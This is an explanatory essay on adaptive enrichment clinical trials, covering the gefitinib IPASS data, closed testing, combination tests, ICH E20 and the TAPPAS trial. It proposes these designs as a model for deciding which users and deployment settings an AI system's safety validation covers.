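# Adaptive enrichment trials as a model for choosing which users and settings an AI system is validated on

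## What is adaptive enrichment, and what would it mean for an AI system?

Adaptive enrichment is a clinical trial design that lets investigators change who can enter while the trial is under way. They begin with a broad group of patients and look at the results at a planned point. If the treatment seems to help only some patients, they may recruit only patients of that kind for the rest of the trial. Tu and Renfro (2024), in *Latest Developments in “Adaptive Enrichment” Clinical Trial Designs in Oncology*, describe its growing use over the last decade or so in cancer medicine, where many newer drugs act on a molecular feature that only some tumours have. People who test AI systems face a similar problem. A system may serve most users well but fail a particular group, or fail in a particular setting, and whoever approves it has to decide for whom the evidence of safety holds.

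### The gefitinib trial

The lung cancer trial IPASS shows how much a trial's result can depend on which patients are in it. In *Gefitinib or Carboplatin–Paclitaxel in Pulmonary Adenocarcinoma*, Mok, Wu and colleagues (2009) compared the drug gefitinib with standard chemotherapy in 1,217 patients in East Asia who had advanced lung cancer and had smoked little or never. Gefitinib blocks the epidermal growth factor receptor, a protein that some tumours depend on. Some patients' tumours have a mutation in the gene for this protein (EGFR). The table gives the share of patients whose tumours responded, meaning they shrank by a standard measure.

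| Patients | Gefitinib | Chemotherapy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,217 | 43.0% | 32.2% | +10.8 points |
| 261 with the EGFR mutation | 71.2% | 47.3% | +23.9 points |
| 176 without it | 1.1% | 23.5% | −22.4 points |

Gefitinib was close to useless for patients without the mutation. Only one of the 91 who received it responded, compared with almost a quarter of those given chemotherapy. Yet across all 437 patients with a known mutation status, gefitinib looks moderately better, with a response rate of 42.6% against 37.9% for chemotherapy. This gap of less than 5 points describes neither group, because it combines a large gain for patients with the mutation and a loss of nearly the same size for patients without it.

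The average also depends on how many patients have the mutation. Mok and colleagues had selected patients by smoking history, tumour type and region, all of which are associated with the mutation, and 59.7% of the tumours they could test had it. In ISEL, an earlier gefitinib trial with unselected patients, the share was 12.1%. If both subgroup results held in a population like ISEL's, gefitinib would average about 17 percentage points below chemotherapy.

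Progression-free survival followed the same pattern. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which patients in the two arms got worse or died, was 0.74 overall, in favour of gefitinib. It was 0.48 for patients with the mutation and 2.85 for those without. Across the whole trial, chemotherapy did better for the first six months and gefitinib did better afterwards. Mok and colleagues attribute this crossover to the mix of patients with and without the mutation.

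IPASS was not an adaptive enrichment trial. The investigators recruited patients with and without the mutation to the end, and planned the comparison by mutation status as an exploratory analysis. Van Der Baan, Knol and colleagues (2011), in *Potential of adaptive clinical trial designs in pharmacogenetic research*, simulated the trial with the option of restricting entry at an interim analysis. Using the response rates from IPASS, the simulated trial continued with only mutation-positive patients in 91% of runs, and the false positive rate stayed at its 2.5% limit. They also tried what they considered a more realistic planning assumption, that patients without the mutation respond equally often (20%) to either treatment. The trial then continued with both groups in 54% of runs and restricted entry in 38%. The rule therefore restricted entry far more often when the drug did much worse than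 chemotherapy in patients without the mutation than when it merely did no better. A real trial of this kind would also have needed a mutation result for each patient at entry, and Mok and colleagues obtained one for barely a third.

### The statistical terms

The treatment effect is the average difference in outcome between people who receive a treatment and comparable people who do not. A subgroup is a part of the trial population that shares a trait, such as the mutation, which the investigators measure beforehand; everyone else forms the complementary subgroup. An interim analysis is a planned look at the data collected so far, before the study ends. It is planned because investigators who choose their groups and rules after seeing the data can nearly always find a group that did well. Writing these choices down first is called prespecification, and it is a central concern of ICH E20,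 the drug regulators' international guideline on adaptive trials.

Tu and Renfro contrast the adaptive design with plain enrichment, which admits only the favoured subgroup from the start. Their example is HERA, a breast cancer trial of trastuzumab that admitted only women whose tumours were positive for the protein HER2. It showed a benefit for those women but could not show whether anyone else might benefit, because no one else took part. Admitting everybody and ignoring the trait risks what Tu and Renfro call a "washing out" of the effect. An adaptive trial starts with everybody, so it collects evidence on the people it may later exclude.

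That flexibility can raise the risk of a Type I error, which means declaring that a treatment works when it does not or, for an AI system, declaring the system safe for a group when it is not. The familywise error rate is the probability of making at least one such error across all the tests in a study. Suppose a drug does nothing and investigators test it at the 2.5% level in five separate subgroups. The chance that it appears to work in at least one is 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 12%. With twenty subgroups, it is about 40%.

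Repeated looks at the data add chances of error, and *Recent innovations in adaptive trial designs* lists this as a difficulty along with the number of subgroups. Selection adds to the problem because when investigators pick a subgroup for its lucky early results, those results remain in the final analysis. Standard tests do not account for this, so they may fail to hold the Type I error rate at its stated level, according to *Confidence intervals for two-stage adaptive designs with subpopulation selection* (2026).

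### Who benefits and who falls ill

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of traits that a trial can use to select patients. Prognostic traits indicate which patients are likely to fall ill or get worse, whatever the treatment, while predictive traits indicate which patients are likely to benefit from the treatment. Recruiting by a prognostic trait gives a trial more events to count, which can make it shorter, but it doesn't show whom the drug helps.

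*An explainable machine learning-based phenomapping strategy for adaptive predictive enrichment* reports a simulation that used patient records from two completed trials, IRIS and SPRINT, and steered recruitment towards patients with the highest predicted benefit. The simulated trials needed up to 18% fewer patients. With one exception, the patients recruited this way had the illness that the trial was counting about as often as the original participants did, so the rule had not simply picked the sickest.

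The IPASS trial shows why a control group is necessary to measure how much more a drug helps one group of patients than another. On gefitinib, the response rate was 70 percentage points higher in patients with the mutation than in those without it. But patients with the mutation also did better on chemotherapy, by about 24 points. Only the remaining 46 points measure how much the effect of gefitinib relative to chemotherapy differed between the two groups. Someone who had seen only the gefitinib arm would have attributed all 70 points to the drug.

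### The same parts in an AI evaluation

A validation study tests a model version, which is one state of an AI system, including its settings, that stays the same until the developer changes it. The study measures how that version performs on people and tasks like those in actual use. The intended use is the developer's statement of what the system is for and who should use it.

A deployment context is the setting and task in which people use the system, such as one hospital, one language or one kind of request. It can matter as much as any trait of the user. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists on stored images but failed in clinics in Thailand, where poor lighting and slow internet connections led it to reject images or time out.

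Language is another example. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), a small study of medical language models, found that all six models answered clinical questions competently in English, but these results did not carry over to Hausa for the class of model that clinics with few resources can run. The study covers one pair of languages and 128 responses, and the two Hausa speakers who scored the answers had no clinical qualification, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is. But it shows how a validation study in English could miss it. If 95% of test users write in English and get a bad answer 1% of the time, and the rest write in another language and get one 30% of the time, the overall failure rate is still under 2.5%.

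A checkpoint is the counterpart of the interim analysis, a planned point at which the evaluators may change who can use the system. The review *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* proposes a similar step in its roadmap, where hospitals decide explicitly whether to expand, revise or stop, and need prespecified evidence of safety and benefit before any expansion. The evaluators also need a tolerance, the highest failure rate at which a group still counts as acceptably safe. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework mostly from Google staff, recommends that clinical and development teams set such thresholds for each application according to its risk, and rejects universal cutoffs.

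Each checkpoint produces a certified population, meaning the users and deployment contexts for which the evidence supports a stated safety claim. This process corresponds to a drug trial as follows.

| Clinical trial | Staged AI evaluation | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | User | Poor: one user brings many different tasks, and the mix of users changes after release |
| Eligibility criteria | Access rules | Good inside a hospital or firm that controls access; poor for a public app |
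| Drug at a set dose | Model version | Good for as long as the developer leaves the version alone |
| Interim analysis | Checkpoint | Good |
| Drug label | Intended use | Poor for general-purpose systems |
| Treatment effect | Failure rate | Poor: a failure rate involves no control group |

A drug label is a poor model for general-purpose AI because it covers a short list of conditions. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues point out that an older medical AI system might only find lung cancer on scans, whereas a general-purpose model has hundreds or thousands of possible tasks. They therefore want developers to test the intended use and common kinds of misuse, including what they call "off-label reliance".

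The last row of the table causes the most statistical difficulty. In an invented example, a symptom checker gives unsafe advice to 6% of users over 75 and 2% of younger users, while the telephone service it would replace errs in 9% and 2% of cases. A checkpoint with a 5% tolerance would exclude the older users, although only they would gain from the switch. In trial terms, age is prognostic here, because older people's problems are harder for anyone to judge, and also predictive, because the system improves on the telephone service only for older users. We can't infer either fact from the system's failure rate alone. An absolute limit may still be the right standard, for instance where the alternative is safe or where nobody needs the system, but it doesn't include the comparison with an alternative that a drug trial makes.

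### Proposals for trial-like stages

In *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020) compared testing medical AI in phases to the phases of drug trials, and described where the analogy fails. You, Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues proposed four phases for hospitals in 2025: safety, efficacy, effectiveness compared with an existing standard, and monitoring.

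In *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials*, Anbil and Khot (2026) describe how the phases work. In the safety phase, the tool runs on old records, or in "silent mode" on new ones, with its output hidden from clinicians and patients. In the efficacy phase, it processes live data, still mostly in the background, while the team checks accuracy and fairness across groups of patients. Several clinical settings then adopt the tool and compare it with current care, and monitoring continues for as long as it is in use. Exposure grows from phase to phase. Although the teams check subgroups, Anbil and Khot describe no rule for narrowing the approval to some of them. Fosset and colleagues make the related criticism that You and colleagues do not specify which causal effect a team must estimate before moving from one phase to the next.

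Randomised trials could supply the missing control group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers studies that randomly assign people to have access to an AI system or not, then measure the effect on what they do. It sets out five principles and 33 guidelines. Investigators should keep the model version fixed during the study and state the population, task and setting for which they expect the findings to hold. The required significance level for new causal claims is 0.5%, compared with 2.5% in the IPASS simulation. These trials measure how well people perform with AI, so a developer who wants to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous answers would have to adapt them.

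Four queries in December 2026, three on a large preprint server and one on the medical index PubMed, found no study that uses adaptive enrichment to decide which users an AI system is certified for. The search was small and would have missed unpublished work inside companies. It did turn up studies that use machine learning to choose patients in drug trials, such as the simulation on IRIS and SPRINT and *Adaptive Identification of Populations with Treatment Benefit in Clinical Trials* (2022).

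The nearest match is Fosset and colleagues' scenario for software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A periodic analysis suggests that the algorithm is harming one group of patients. The hospital returns that group to standard care and keeps using the algorithm for everyone else. Engineers retrain the algorithm on data from the pause, and the trial then resumes for the group with the retrained algorithm. In a more detailed version of the scenario, the predictions become unreliable three months after launch for patients aged 70 and over, and the replacement must pass fairness checks and a seven-day silent test before it goes live.

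This resembles enrichment in that an interim result removes a subgroup, but Fosset and colleagues want to repair the system and bring the excluded patients back, whereas an enrichment trial would finish with a narrower claim. Their scenario is hypothetical, and they ask only for "the appropriate statistical analysis" to handle the error rates of a study that stops and restarts in one subgroup.

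## How does a trial decide at an interim look whom to keep recruiting?

Statisticians have developed ways for a drug trial to stop recruiting one group of patients partway through and still keep its error rates within their limits. The simplest design has two stages. Between them, the investigators make one planned choice, whether to keep recruiting from the full population, F, or only from a subgroup, S. At the end, they use data from both stages to test the drug.

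### The choice at the interim analysis

An invented trial compares a drug with a placebo. Stage 1 enrols 400 patients, 200 in S and 200 outside it, and half of each group receives the drug. The outcome is a symptom score, and the table gives the drug's effect in standard deviations (SD) of that score. The z-statistic is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true effect due to chance. If the drug has no effect, z exceeds 1.96 in 2.5% of trials, so 1.96 is the threshold for a one-sided test at the 2.5% level.

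| Group | Patients in stage 1 | Estimated effect | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 200 | 0.28 SD | 2.0 |
| Complementary subgroup | 200 | −0.04 SD | −0.3 |
| F | 400 | 0.12 SD | 1.2 |

The investigators now have four options.

| Decision | Who can join in stage 2 | What the trial may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with F | Everyone | The drug helps on average in F |
| Continue with F and test both | Everyone | The drug helps in F, in S or in both |
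| Restrict to S | Only patients in S | The drug helps in S |
| Stop | Nobody | No benefit shown |

A simple rule for this trial could first check the estimated effect in the complementary subgroup. If that effect is at least 0.1 SD, everyone remains eligible. If it is lower, the trial continues with S alone, provided that the estimated effect in S is at least 0.1 SD, and otherwise it stops. On the figures above, the trial would recruit only from S.

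Such a rule will sometimes choose wrongly, because the interim estimates are rough. With 200 patients in the complementary subgroup, the standard error of the effect there is 0.14 SD. If the drug's true benefit in these patients is 0.2 SD, the estimate would still fall below 0.1 SD in 24% of trials, and those trials would stop recruiting people who benefit. An interim analysis with half as many of these patients would raise that figure to 31%, and one with twice as many would lower it to 16%. But a later analysis leaves less of the recruitment to redirect.

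The speed of recruitment matters too. If the trial enrols 40 patients a month and measures the outcome after a year, the first 400 patients take ten months to enrol, and their last results arrive in month 22. By then another 480 patients could have joined, which is more than the whole of stage 2. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), the American regulator's copy of the international draft guideline, warns against adaptive designs when enrolment is this fast relative to the time needed to measure the outcome.

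### Why an ordinary final test goes wrong

The investigators chose S for its good stage 1 results. If they pooled the S patients from both stages and tested them as if the trial had always been about S, any luck in those stage 1 results would count towards the final result.

Suppose the drug has no effect, S is half of F, and the investigators always carry forward whichever of the two has the higher z. If the two stages are weighted equally, an ordinary test at the 2.5% level will falsely show a benefit in about 3.7% of trials. The figure rises to about 4.5% if the investigators choose between two groups of patients that do not overlap, and to about 9% with five such groups. That 9% is far above the 2.5% limit, but it is below the 12% that would come from testing five groups separately, because the new patients in stage 2 reduce the influence of chance results from stage 1.

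Investigators could avoid the problem by discarding the stage 1 data and testing S on the new patients alone. This would be valid because the new patients' results did not affect the choice of S. However, it would waste the stage 1 data from the 200 patients in S, and the stage 2 data alone would need to give a z above 1.96.

### Combining the stages

A combination test lets the investigators keep the stage 1 data. They calculate a separate p-value for each stage, which is the probability of a result at least that good if the drug does nothing. In the inverse-normal version, they convert each p-value back into a z-statistic and add the two with weights that they fixed before the trial:

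z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, where w₁² + w₂² = 1

With equal weights, this amounts to adding the two z-statistics and dividing by √2, or about 1.414.

The method works because stage 2 consists of new patients. If the drug does nothing for the people recruited, z₂ follows the standard bell curve regardless of what happened in stage 1 or why the investigators chose those people. For a single hypothesis fixed in advance, the weighted sum then follows the same curve, so 1.96 remains the right threshold.

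The weights have to stay fixed, however. If the stages give z-values of 2.0 and 0.3, equal weights produce a combined z of 1.63, which is not significant. An analyst who could choose the weights after seeing the results would put nearly everything on stage 1 and reach 2.02. Fixed weights have a drawback when the investigators change the size of stage 2, because each patient in the larger stage then counts for less than each patient in the smaller one.

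The stages must also be separate, which is harder when the outcome is the time until something happens. In the lung cancer trial IPASS, a patient could have joined before an interim analysis and got worse after it. If investigators had used early signs in such patients to choose a population, the later results would no longer have been independent of the choice. FDA's E20 draft points out that this can inflate the Type I error rate even with a combination test. To address this, investigators can define each stage by when patients enrolled and fix the length of follow-up or the number of events for each stage in advance. Alternatively, they can choose the population by a strict rule that uses only the primary outcome.

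### Closed testing

A combination test does not by itself correct for having chosen S over F. For that, the investigators need closed testing, which begins with a list of null hypotheses, the statements of "no benefit" that a trial tries to reject:

- H_S: the drug does not help in S.
- H_F: the drug does not help on average in F.
- H_FS: both statements are true. This is the joint hypothesis, or intersection.

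To conclude that the drug helps in S, the investigators must reject both H_S and H_FS, each at the 2.5% level. To conclude that it helps in F, they must reject both H_F and H_FS.

This keeps the familywise error rate at or below 2.5% in every case. If the drug helps neither population, the investigators can draw a false conclusion only if they reject H_FS, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. If it helps on average in F but not in S, the only possible false conclusion is that it helps in S. To draw that conclusion they must reject H_S, which also happens at most 2.5% of the time. The same reasoning applies if the drug helps in S but not on average in F.

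The joint hypothesis needs a p-value that accounts for both populations. One choice is the Simes method, which uses either twice the lower p-value or the higher p-value, whichever is smaller. Doubling the lower p-value corrects for having two chances at a good result. The higher p-value matters when both results are good. The Simes method is valid here because S is part of F, so their results tend to rise and fall together.

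In *Optimizing Randomized Trial Designs to Distinguish which Subpopulations Benefit from Treatment*, Rosenblum and van der Laan (2010) trace the use of closed testing with combined p-values to Bauer and Köhne in 1994 and Kieser and colleagues in 1999. They call this approach an important advance but propose a different method.

### The example worked through

In stage 1 of the invented trial, z was 2.0 in S and 1.2 in F, giving p-values of 0.0228 and 0.115. The Simes p-value for the joint hypothesis is the smaller of twice the lower p-value (0.0455) and the higher p-value (0.115). It is therefore 0.0455, which corresponds to a z of 1.69.

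The investigators recruit only from S in stage 2, enrolling 200 more of these patients. They therefore use the stage 2 result in S to test both H_S and H_FS. This is valid because H_FS can be true only if H_S is also true. The table shows two ways the trial could end.

| Hypothesis | Stage 1 z | Combined z if stage 2 gives 1.6 | Combined z if stage 2 gives 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H_S | 2.00 | 2.55 | 2.12 |
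| H_FS | 1.69 | 2.33 | 1.90 |
| Conclusion | | The drug helps in S | No benefit shown |

If the stage 2 z is 1.6, both combined values exceed 1.96 and the investigators can claim a benefit in S. If it is 1.0, the combined value for S is 2.12, which would be enough if S were the only hypothesis. But the combined value for the joint hypothesis is only 1.90, so they can't claim a benefit.

That failure results from the correction for selecting S at the interim analysis. If the investigators had planned from the start to test only S, they would have needed a z of about 0.77 in stage 2. Because they chose S at the interim analysis, they need 1.08. They would have needed 1.96 if they had discarded stage 1, so most of the early evidence still counts after the correction.

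Each extra subgroup that investigators name "just in case" makes it harder to confirm the one that matters. If S had been the best of five candidate groups and the other four had shown little effect, the investigators would multiply its p-value by five and would need about 1.57 in stage 2, so a result of 1.6 would only just pass.

Restricting recruitment to S can still make the trial more likely to show a benefit. Suppose the true effect is 0.2 SD in S and zero in everyone else, and the investigators can recruit 400 more patients. If they continue with F and test only F, half of the new patients gain nothing, and the trial has about a 28% chance of showing a benefit in F. If they recruit all 400 from S, the chance of showing a benefit in S is about 82%. Even with 200 new patients, all from S, it is about 63%. These figures start from the stage 1 results above and account for the power lost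 to closed testing.

*Optimizing subgroup selection in two‐stage adaptive enrichment and umbrella designs* (Ballarini, Burnett and colleagues, 2021) uses conditional error rates as another way to construct the final test. After stage 1, statisticians calculate the probability that the original test would reject each null hypothesis if that hypothesis were true. They then allow the stage 2 test that same probability of error, whatever changes the investigators make.

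In the invented trial, the conditional error rate for H_S is 22%, which gives the same 0.77 threshold as before. Ballarini and colleagues divide patients into groups that do not overlap, so their joint hypothesis is that the drug helps neither S nor the complementary subgroup. They test it with a Bonferroni correction, which splits the permitted error between the groups. With an equal split, the conditional error rate for the joint hypothesis is about 12%, and the stage 2 z must reach about 1.17. In the example, 1.6 still passes and 1.0 still fails.

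### Eligibility on a continuous marker

Many traits, such as the amount of a protein in a tumour, have no natural dividing line, and investigators may not know at the outset how much of the protein a patient needs for the drug to work. In *Adaptive enrichment designs for clinical trials* (2013), Noah Simon and Richard Simon presented designs for this problem that let investigators update the entry criteria repeatedly as results accumulate. A trial might begin by admitting patients with any level of a marker, then admit only those above 30 on a scale of 100, and later only those above 45.

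Simon and Simon control the false-positive rate by testing a single null hypothesis, that the drug makes no difference for any patient. If that hypothesis is true, each new batch of patients provides a fair comparison between the randomised arms, wherever the investigators set the cut-off. They can therefore combine the batches in one test without correcting separately for each cut-off they tried.

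The weakness is that rejecting the hypothesis that the drug helps nobody shows only that it helps somebody, not that it helps everyone above 45 or fails everyone below. Rosenblum and van der Laan make this criticism of an earlier group of designs by Follmann, which also tested only a global null hypothesis. To write a drug label, a regulator needs to know more than that the drug helps somebody.

### A single test for the chosen population

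Rosenblum and van der Laan developed their own design with antidepressants in mind. A meta-analysis by Kirsch and colleagues had suggested that some common antidepressants might work no better than placebo in moderate depression, although they worked better in severe depression. But the evidence included 34 studies of severe depression and only one of moderate depression. A trial of a new antidepressant could therefore start with both groups and drop one if the results justified it.

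After stage 1, the investigators in this design either continue with both groups in the same proportions or recruit only from the group with the higher z. At the end they run one test, for the population they recruited in stage 2. Unusually, the stage 1 part of this test always uses the result for all patients, even if the trial continues with only one group.

This removes the most direct source of inflation, because the lucky subgroup result never enters the final test. If the drug does nothing for anyone, the overall stage 1 result and the stage 2 result both follow the standard curve, so their weighted sum does too.

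A different error can occur when the drug works in only one group. Its success there would raise the overall stage 1 result, which could falsely support a claim about the other group. However, if the trial restricts recruitment, it must choose the group with the higher z, and a group that doesn't benefit will rarely have the higher z. For example, if the drug helps severe patients enough to give them an expected z of 3 in stage 1, moderate patients will have the higher z in fewer than 2% of trials.

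Rosenblum and van der Laan prove that, in large samples, a threshold of 1.645 keeps the familywise error rate at or below 5%. A trial with no adaptation uses the same threshold, and they call this result surprising. They also report that closed testing with combined p-values has strictly lower power for their class of designs, meaning it is less likely to detect a real benefit.

Rosenblum and van der Laan's test does not do better on every set of results, though. In the invented trial, it would combine the stage 1 result for F with the stage 2 result for S, which gives 1.98 or 1.56, and only the first exceeds 1.645. The closed test with the Simes method gave 2.33 and 1.90 for the joint hypothesis, so at the 5% level it would confirm the benefit in S both times. It does better here because it uses the strong early result in S, whereas their statistic includes the patients outside S, who showed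 no benefit.

Their guarantee also depends on the selection rule. The proof would not cover a committee that chose the group with the lower z, perhaps because the other group had worrying side effects.

### Bayesian rules

Bayesian rules start from a prior, a statement of how plausible different effects were before the trial. Investigators update it with the stage 1 results to get a posterior probability that the drug helps each group. They might keep recruiting from a group while this probability is above 50%.

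The prior can change the decision. If the investigators treat all effects as equally plausible beforehand, the stage 1 results of the invented trial give a 98% probability of benefit in S and 38% in the complementary subgroup, so the trial would close the latter. Suppose instead that they expect an effect of about 0.1 SD in each group, give or take 0.2 SD, with a correlation of 0.5 between the groups. Evidence of benefit in one group is then also moderate evidence of benefit in the other. The probabilities become 96% and 62%, and both groups stay open.

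Ballarini and colleagues choose the design with the highest average score under a prior on the treatment effects. A trial gets points for each subgroup in which it demonstrates a benefit, in proportion to the subgroup's share of the patient population. The best design may split recruitment between subgroups, for example by taking 80% of stage 2 patients from one and 20% from the other. Ballarini and colleagues advise against vague priors because these give weight to implausible effects, such as very large harms. They also acknowledge that a positive test gets points even when the true effect is tiny or negative, and suggest a correction.

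In this design, the Bayesian calculation sets when the interim analysis takes place, what share of patients to recruit from each subgroup at each stage, and how the Bonferroni correction splits the permitted error between the subgroups, including any change to that split after the interim analysis. The final test still uses conventional closed testing, so a poor prior can make recruitment less efficient but can't push the Type I error rate above its limit. Under the E20 draft, such a trial must meet the same standards as any other adaptive trial. The draft is more cautious about trials whose final conclusion depends on a prior taken from outside data. For these, sponsors (the companies or institutions responsible for a trial) should justify the data, simulate what happens if the prior conflicts with the new results, and also analyse the trial without that prior. A footnote describes the Bayesian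 section as "not fully harmonized", so regulators had yet to agree on how widely such methods should apply.

### What regulators ask for

E20 comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and companies agree on common standards. ICH endorsed the draft for consultation on 25 June 2025. Section 4.3 covers trials that select their population at an interim analysis.

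ICH first asks for earlier trials or biological evidence suggesting that the balance of benefit and risk is meaningfully better in the subgroup. Investigators would normally settle this in an exploratory trial, so a sponsor has to explain why it is still an open question in a trial meant to confirm that the drug works. The sponsor should also name every candidate population in advance and justify the cut-off if the trait is measured on a scale. This is hard to reconcile with designs like Simon and Simon's, which find the cut-off during the trial.

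When the trial continues with everyone, ICH also wants adequate data on the complementary subgroup, the patients outside S, because the test in the full population can show a benefit even if they gain nothing. Suppose the drug improves scores by 0.3 SD in S and does nothing for the other half of the patients. The average effect is 0.15 SD, and a trial of 800 patients that observed exactly these effects would have a z of 2.12 for F, enough to show a benefit. The sponsor should also state beforehand what effect the trial must find outside S to justify a conclusion about everyone.

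If the trial drops a group, the sponsor needs a plan for the patients from that group who are already taking part. Choosing whom to keep recruiting based on the better interim result also tends to make the final estimates exaggerate the effect, a bias known as the winner's curse. ICH asks sponsors to consider adjusted estimates that reduce this bias.

ICH generally recommends statistical methods that remain valid if the committee reviewing the results departs from the planned rule. For example, if the rule selects S but patients in S have developed an unexpected heart problem, the committee should be able to weigh the side effects and choose differently. Closed testing with a combination test allows this without raising the Type I error rate. Sponsors should still write down the rule they expect to use, because without it they can't calculate how often the trial would choose the right population.

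For complicated designs, sponsors estimate such figures by simulating the trial many times. ICH suggests that estimating the Type I error rate may require 100,000 or more simulations. With 1,000, a true rate of 2.5% could easily appear as anything from 1.5% to 3.5%, whereas 100,000 narrow the margin to about 0.1 percentage points either way. Simulations can't cover every possible set of conditions, so ICH expects extra justification for a design when they are the only evidence for its error rate.

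Industry has broadly welcomed the draft ICH E20 guideline but objects to part of it. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports companies' complaint that they would have to work harder to justify an adaptive design than a conventional one. They would have to do so because ICH's position is that a sponsor should compare the proposed design with simpler alternatives and show why the trial needs to adapt. EMA's *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline on adaptive designs* includes a request for explicit recognition of trials that use biological markers to guide their design.

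The FDA issued E20 in September 2025 as a draft that was "not for implementation", and no announcement found by early December 2026 shows that it has become final. The ICH Assembly was due to meet on 17 and 18 November 2026, and RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* reports that the adoption of a different guideline, on how long drugs keep, was announced on 19 November. Until ICH completes a final version, the draft does not replace each regulator's existing guidance.

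### Who sees the interim results

Someone has to see how each patient subgroup is doing to decide which ones to keep recruiting. ICH strongly recommends that only two bodies see these unblinded results, which compare patients on the drug with patients on placebo. An independent statistical group prepares the analysis, and an independent data monitoring committee reviews it. Neither should belong to the sponsor or help run the trial. The committee needs at least one statistician with experience of interim monitoring and the methods the trial uses.

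The main reason is that people behave differently once they know the results. In the invented trial, the effect in F after stage 1 was only 0.12 SD. Doctors who heard this might conclude that the drug does not work, although there are too few data to show it. They might stop referring patients, or refer only those with no other options. Patients might drop out or stop taking their tablets. Stage 2 would then differ from stage 1 in both its patients and its conditions, and no statistical method could reliably correct for the difference. Closed testing corrects for the choice of population, but not for changes in how people run the trial.

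A sponsor also has an interest in the result, so ICH wants the committee to give its recommendation without the figures behind it. The committee might tell designated staff, who work apart from the trial team, to "continue with S only". The sponsor and the committee have to discuss the possible decisions in detail before the trial so that the sponsor can act on such a message. If the sponsor believes some of its staff need to see unblinded data, it must give compelling reasons in advance and record who saw what.

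The decision itself can reveal interim results. If a trial changes its sample size by a formula, anyone who knows the formula and the new size can work out the interim effect. ICH suggests rules under which a wide range of results leads to the same decision, and allows sponsors to keep the details in a confidential document. An enrichment trial can't hide its decision, because hospitals must know whom they may enrol. But under the invented trial's rule, an outsider would learn only that the effect was below 0.1 SD in the complementary subgroup and at least 0.1 SD in S.

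Because confidentiality may fail, ICH also wants investigators to compare the results from before and after the interim analysis. In the invented trial, the estimated effect in S was 0.28 SD in stage 1. A stage 2 z of 1.6 corresponds to 0.23 SD, and a z of 1.0 to 0.14 SD. Some decline is normal when investigators pick a group for its good early results, and with 200 patients per stage, chance alone could produce either drop. The comparison is therefore more useful if investigators also check whether the kind of patients enrolled in S, or the way doctors treated them, changed after the interim analysis.

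## How well have enrichment trials worked?

Few trials have used adaptive enrichment, and the best-known examples mostly kept their full population. PANDA's *Adaptive Population Enrichment (APE)*, part of an online guide to adaptive trials, describes these designs as new and uncommon. Much of the evidence about them therefore comes from simulations and from reanalyses of older trials.

### TAPPAS

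The TAPPAS trial tested a new antibody, carotuximab, in patients with angiosarcoma, a rare cancer that starts in the lining of blood vessels. Patients took an existing drug, pazopanib, either alone or with the antibody. Mehta, Liu and Theuer described the design in *An adaptive population enrichment phase III trial of TRC105 and pazopanib* (2019). They suspected the antibody worked better against tumours in the skin, but the evidence was slight. An earlier study included 12 patients who had never taken a drug of pazopanib's type. Four of the six with skin tumours stayed on the combination longer than they had on their previous chemotherapy, compared with three of the other six. The only two lasting complete responses in that study were also in patients with skin tumours.

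The interim rule used conditional power, the probability that the trial will end with a significant result, given the data so far. An independent committee was to calculate it for all patients and for those with skin tumours.

| Zone | Conditional power, all patients | Conditional power, skin tumours | Recruitment after the first 120 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Above 95% | Not used | 70 more of either type |
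| Promising | 30% to 95% | Not used | 220 more of either type |
| Enrichment | Below 30% | 50% or more | 160 more, skin tumours only |
| Unfavourable | Below 30% | Below 50% | 70 more of either type, unless the committee stops the trial |

The trial enrolled 128 patients, and the interim analysis covered 123 of them. *Efficacy and Safety of TRC105 Plus Pazopanib vs Pazopanib Alone* (Jones, Ravi and colleagues, 2022) reported that adding the antibody did not extend progression-free survival. The median was 4.2 months with the antibody and 4.3 months without it, and the hazard ratio was 0.98. The 64 patients with skin tumours were expected to benefit most, but they showed no benefit either, with a hazard ratio of 1.07. Anaemia developed in 44% of patients on the combination, compared with 9% on pazopanib alone.

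According to PANDA, conditional power was below 5% both overall and in the skin group. The committee recommended stopping the trial, so it never narrowed its population.

Jones and colleagues conclude that the adaptive design worked well. The trial enrolled fewer than the 340 patients it could have grown to, but a conventional trial with an early check for futility could have stopped at the same point. TAPPAS also did not establish whether the two groups differ. The 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio in the skin group ran from 0.43 to 2.67, which includes both a large benefit and serious harm. Carotuximab may have had little benefit in any group. The review *Endoglin Targeting* reports that it also failed in a trial of 150 patients with kidney cancer, who took it with a different drug.

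Before the trial, Mehta and colleagues had simulated how much the adaptive design would gain. In one scenario, the true hazard ratio was 0.55 for skin tumours and 0.75 for the others. The adaptive trial and a fixed trial with the same average number of patients each had about a 70% chance of success, but the fixed trial finished about five months sooner. The fixed design did better when the two groups responded alike, but worse when their responses differed more than in this scenario.

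The adaptive trial and the fixed trial each have a 70% chance of success overall. Mehta and colleagues argue that the real advantage of the adaptive trial appears after the interim analysis, because its chance of success rises to 81% in the enrichment zone and 84% in the promising zone. Those figures leave out the trials that land in the unfavourable zone, which bring the average down to 70%. The fixed trial's 70% also averages over good and bad starts, so the overall figures are the right ones to compare. Burnett and Jennison's *Adaptive enrichment trials: What are the benefits?* (2021) compared enrichment designs with fixed ones and also showed that the gain can be small.

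### Other trials that planned for enrichment

The PECARN trial gave a probiotic or a placebo to children with acute gastroenteritis. PANDA reports that the trial's interim results did not trigger enrichment, so recruitment continued in both subgroups. The probiotic did not work, and its effect was similar in the two subgroups.

DAWN tested thrombectomy, in which doctors remove a clot from a brain artery through a catheter, in people whose stroke had begun 6 to 24 hours earlier. The investigators could have restricted later recruitment to patients with less brain damage on their scans, but they never did. The trial stopped early because thrombectomy was clearly better than standard care.

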